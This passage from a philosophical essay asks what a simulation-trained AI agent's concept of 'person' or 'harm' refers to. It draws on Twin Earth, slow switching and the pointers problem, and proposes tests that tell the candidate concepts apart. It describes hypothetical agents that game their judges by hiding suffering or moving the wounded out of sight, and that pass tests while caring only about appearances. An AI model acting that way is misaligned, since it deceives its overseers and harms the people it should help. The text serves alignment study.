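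Much then depends on whether the agent's concept of a person is more like "hair" or "friend". If the agent thinks of a person as the kind of creature that lives in these houses and bleeds when it falls, its concept probably refers to villagers. If it thinks of a person as someone who can suffer and has plans of their own, the concept applies to real people from the start. Developers could aim for the second kind of concept by varying the villagers' bodies so much that only their minds had anything in common.

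But the villagers would need minds, or at least a good imitation of them. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, objects to Chalmers that virtual things always implement only some aspects of their originals. A virtual calculator really calculates, but a virtual person might walk, talk and bleed without feeling anything. If so, nobody in the village could suffer, and the agent's neutral concept would apply to no one there. This would suit the developers, because the first beings the concept correctly applied to would be the people outside the simulation.

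Chalmers considers a causal theory of reference too loose to support his conclusion, so he does not rely on one. Chemists once explained burning by a substance they called phlogiston. The word had many causal links to real fires but referred to nothing. Thousands of encounters with villagers therefore do not guarantee that the agent's concept refers to villagers, or to anything.

### Reference that changes after release

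Even if the concept refers to villagers on the day of release, its reference may change later. Tyler Burge and Paul Boghossian discussed a case called slow switching, in which someone secretly moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. At first his word "water" still refers to the water at home. After he has spent years drinking XYZ and talking about it with his neighbours, the word refers to XYZ, even though he hasn't noticed any change.

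The village agent's concept might come to refer to real people in the same way, after enough time among them. Chalmers makes a related point about someone who entered a simulation only yesterday, whose thoughts still refer to the outside world because they have lived most of their life there. A newly released agent is in the reverse position. It has spent its whole life in the village, so its concept may still refer to the simulated villagers.

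Philosophers disagree about what happens to the old concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* lists several possibilities: the new concept may replace the old one or exist alongside it, the resulting concept may cover both substances, or there may be no fact about which concept a given sentence expresses. Jane Heal concludes that the switch is complete when remembered samples from the new place become the standard for judging everything else. In the first days, Oscar would still explain "water" by pointing to last week's bath as well as to the glass in front of him.

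An agent's promises would be hard to interpret during such a change. Suppose it says, a year after release, "I have always protected people, and I will protect this man." If "people" gets its meaning from the man, the agent has misdescribed its childhood, but if the word gets its meaning from the childhood, the promise may not cover him. Heal shows that the arguments for the two readings of a similar sentence about water are equally good.

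Asking the agent what its concept refers to would not help much. Burge points out that a thought such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" makes itself true. Oscar is right when he thinks it on Earth and when he thinks it on Twin Earth, even though the thought has changed. An agent that says "by people I mean people" is also right, whichever beings its concept refers to. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* describes a thinker who has moved back and forth several times and learns of the moves but not their dates, so he cannot tell which substance last year's thoughts were about. Developers who kept returning the agent to the simulation for new tests could put it in the same position.

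If long contact with people can make the concept refer to people, long contact with something else can later shift its reference away from them. An agent that spent ten years in a training hospital full of patient simulators might end up with a concept of injury that refers mainly to the simulators.

### Whether developers should care

A practical developer could answer that what the agent's concept refers to makes no difference to an injured person. Safety requires that the agent help injured people and avoid injuring them. If it will do that in every situation it ever meets, it has the right dispositions.

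The twin agents support this reply. They have the same weights, so they do the same thing in the same situation, and releasing one is as safe as releasing the other. Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical replica of himself that comes into existence by chance. On some historical theories, Swampman's thoughts are about nothing because he has no past, but he would still treat his neighbours as Davidson would.

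The reply is correct about the twins, but no developer knows what an agent will do in every situation. The developers have seen it act in a few hundred or a few thousand situations and have to predict the rest. For that purpose, each candidate content is a compact hypothesis about how the agent would act in situations they haven't tested.

Suppose that after its release, the agent knows the village was a simulation and guards the building that holds the village's computer. During a fire, a technician lies unconscious on the floor, and the drive with the only copy of the village is about to burn. The agent has time to carry only one of them out.

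| What the representation is about | Drive holds one villager | Drive holds 300 villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to persons | Saves the technician | Saves the technician |
| Harm to persons or simulated persons | Depends on how much a villager counts | Depends on how much a villager counts |
| Harm to simulated persons | Saves the villager | Saves the village |
| Whatever looks like harm | Saves whichever looks worse | Saves whichever looks worse |
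| Whatever sets off the innate signal | Does whatever quiets the signal soonest | Does whatever quiets the signal soonest |

An agent that cares about appearances might leave the technician because he looks asleep and the villagers on a monitor are screaming. An agent that wants to quiet its own signal might walk out of the room. Both would pass a test in which a single casualty was in plain view and helping was the only option.

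The row for persons or simulated persons needs some arithmetic. Let the technician count as 1 and each villager as $w$. With $n$ villagers on the drive, the agent abandons the technician when

$$n\,w > 1$$

If $w$ is 0.01, the agent saves the technician rather than a village of one, ten or fifty, and a tester who tried only those sizes would conclude that it cared only about real people. With 300 villagers, the drive counts as 3 people, so the agent saves it and the technician dies. Whether that choice is wrong depends on whether the villagers have minds. If they do, some people would defend the choice, but the developers would surely want to know about it before the fire.

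Reference can also affect what an agent does through the agent's own reflection. An agent may care about whatever its concept has really been about, just as someone who loves an old painting cares whether it is the original. If the village agent and its twin are told the truth about their pasts, one will learn that the people it loved were software, and the other that they were living humans. Although the two started with identical weights, they may act differently from then on because their histories differ.

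### The pointers problem

John Wentworth described a closely related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He argues that what people value depends on latent variables, which are things in their picture of the world that they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether somebody far away is suffering. Suppose an AI tries to learn a person's values by showing the person pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country the pictures barely show. The person ranks that world equal to a peaceful one, although they would much prefer the peaceful one if they knew about the genocide.

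In symbols, the person cares about $u(Z)$, where $Z$ is how things really are, but can rank worlds only by an estimate based on what they have seen, $X$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(Z)\mid X\big]$$

Two worlds that give the person the same $X$ get the same rank, however different $Z$ is. *the pointers problem distilled* concludes that an AI trained only on such rankings will optimise people's estimates of what they value. It could raise those estimates by ending the suffering or by hiding it.

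The village agent's human judges have the same weakness. They score what they can see, so they might give the same marks to an agent that tends the wounded and one that moves them out of sight. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* notes that people have used the term "pointers problem" for several related problems, and two of them arise here. First, the developers have to direct the agent at a real person's suffering as they understand it, but the agent's model of the world may contain no matching variable. Second, even if it does, they still have to establish that the variable tracks the suffering and not the evidence for it.

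Wentworth's problem is how to point a machine at human values, while the disjunction problem is how to determine what an existing representation is about. Both raise the question of whether the concept refers to "harm to persons" or "whatever looks like harm", because a person who cannot see the genocide and an agent that cannot see the internal bleeding both give the answer that appearances support.

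### Tests that narrow the candidates

Developers can look for situations in which the candidates predict different choices and test the agent there. To test whether the agent cares about the innate signal, they could give it a switch that silences the signal for an hour but does nothing for the injured villager in front of it. An agent that cares about the signal should be tempted to press the switch. To test whether it cares about appearances, they could offer it a choice between a groaning dummy and a quiet man whose medical report, which the agent has read, describes a ruptured spleen.

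The choice between a real person and a simulated one is harder to stage, but it can be done without a fire. Dries Bostyn's team found volunteers willing to receive a real, painful shock, and a much milder shock would be enough here. The developers could tell a copy of the agent that the village was simulated, then let it spare either a volunteer or some villagers. They could estimate $w$ by increasing the number of villagers until the agent chose to spare them instead of the volunteer. This estimate would apply to mild pain, and the agent might weigh deaths differently.

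Another test is to fool the agent and then show it the truth. Suppose it rushes to a figure under a fallen beam and finds a dummy. If its concept is about persons, it has made a mistake, so it should leave the dummy and check for breathing next time. It has made no mistake if its concept is about appearances, and it may go on bandaging the dummy. Sanford Goldberg similarly suggests that we should perhaps interpret Oscar's words partly by which readings he would disavow once he heard about the switch.

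The same test can help show whether a copy's concept refers to real persons, simulated persons, or both. When the copy learns that the villagers were software, it might regard its years of helping them as a mistake, which would suggest that its concept was about real persons. It might see no mistake in helping either group, which would suggest that the concept covers both. Or it might decide that its mistake was helping the real people outside the simulation, which would suggest that the concept was about simulated persons. Developers should judge by what the copy does next, because an agent can learn to say "I was fooled" as easily as it learns to say "sorry". They should not rely on its assessor scores alone either. The assessor may respond to simulated persons even when the copy knows they are not real, just as people who gave electric shocks to a virtual woman in a laboratory sweated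 although they knew she was not real.

Developers can also check whether the agent pays to find out what is really there. Suppose that saving a person is worth 1 to it, that going to help means abandoning a job worth 0.6, and that a distant figure is equally likely to be a person or a dummy. Going without checking is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so an agent that cares about persons would stay at its job. If it can look through binoculars at a cost of 0.05, it finds a person half the time and gains 0.4, so looking is worth

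$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.6) - 0.05 = 0.15$$

and it should look. An agent that cares about appearances already sees a figure that looks hurt. Going is worth 0.4 to it at once, and the binoculars would only cost it 0.05. An agent that wants to quiet its innate signal may prefer not to look at all, in case it sees something worse. Some agents will look out of curiosity, so the developers should also offer evidence that has no bearing on whether anyone is hurt, and see whether the agent pays for that too.

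An agent that did well on all of these tests probably would not care only about appearances or its own signal. But its concept could still refer either to persons or to anything that passes every check the agent can make. To tell which, the developers would need a counterfeit person that the agent could never expose, and a way to know that it was a counterfeit.
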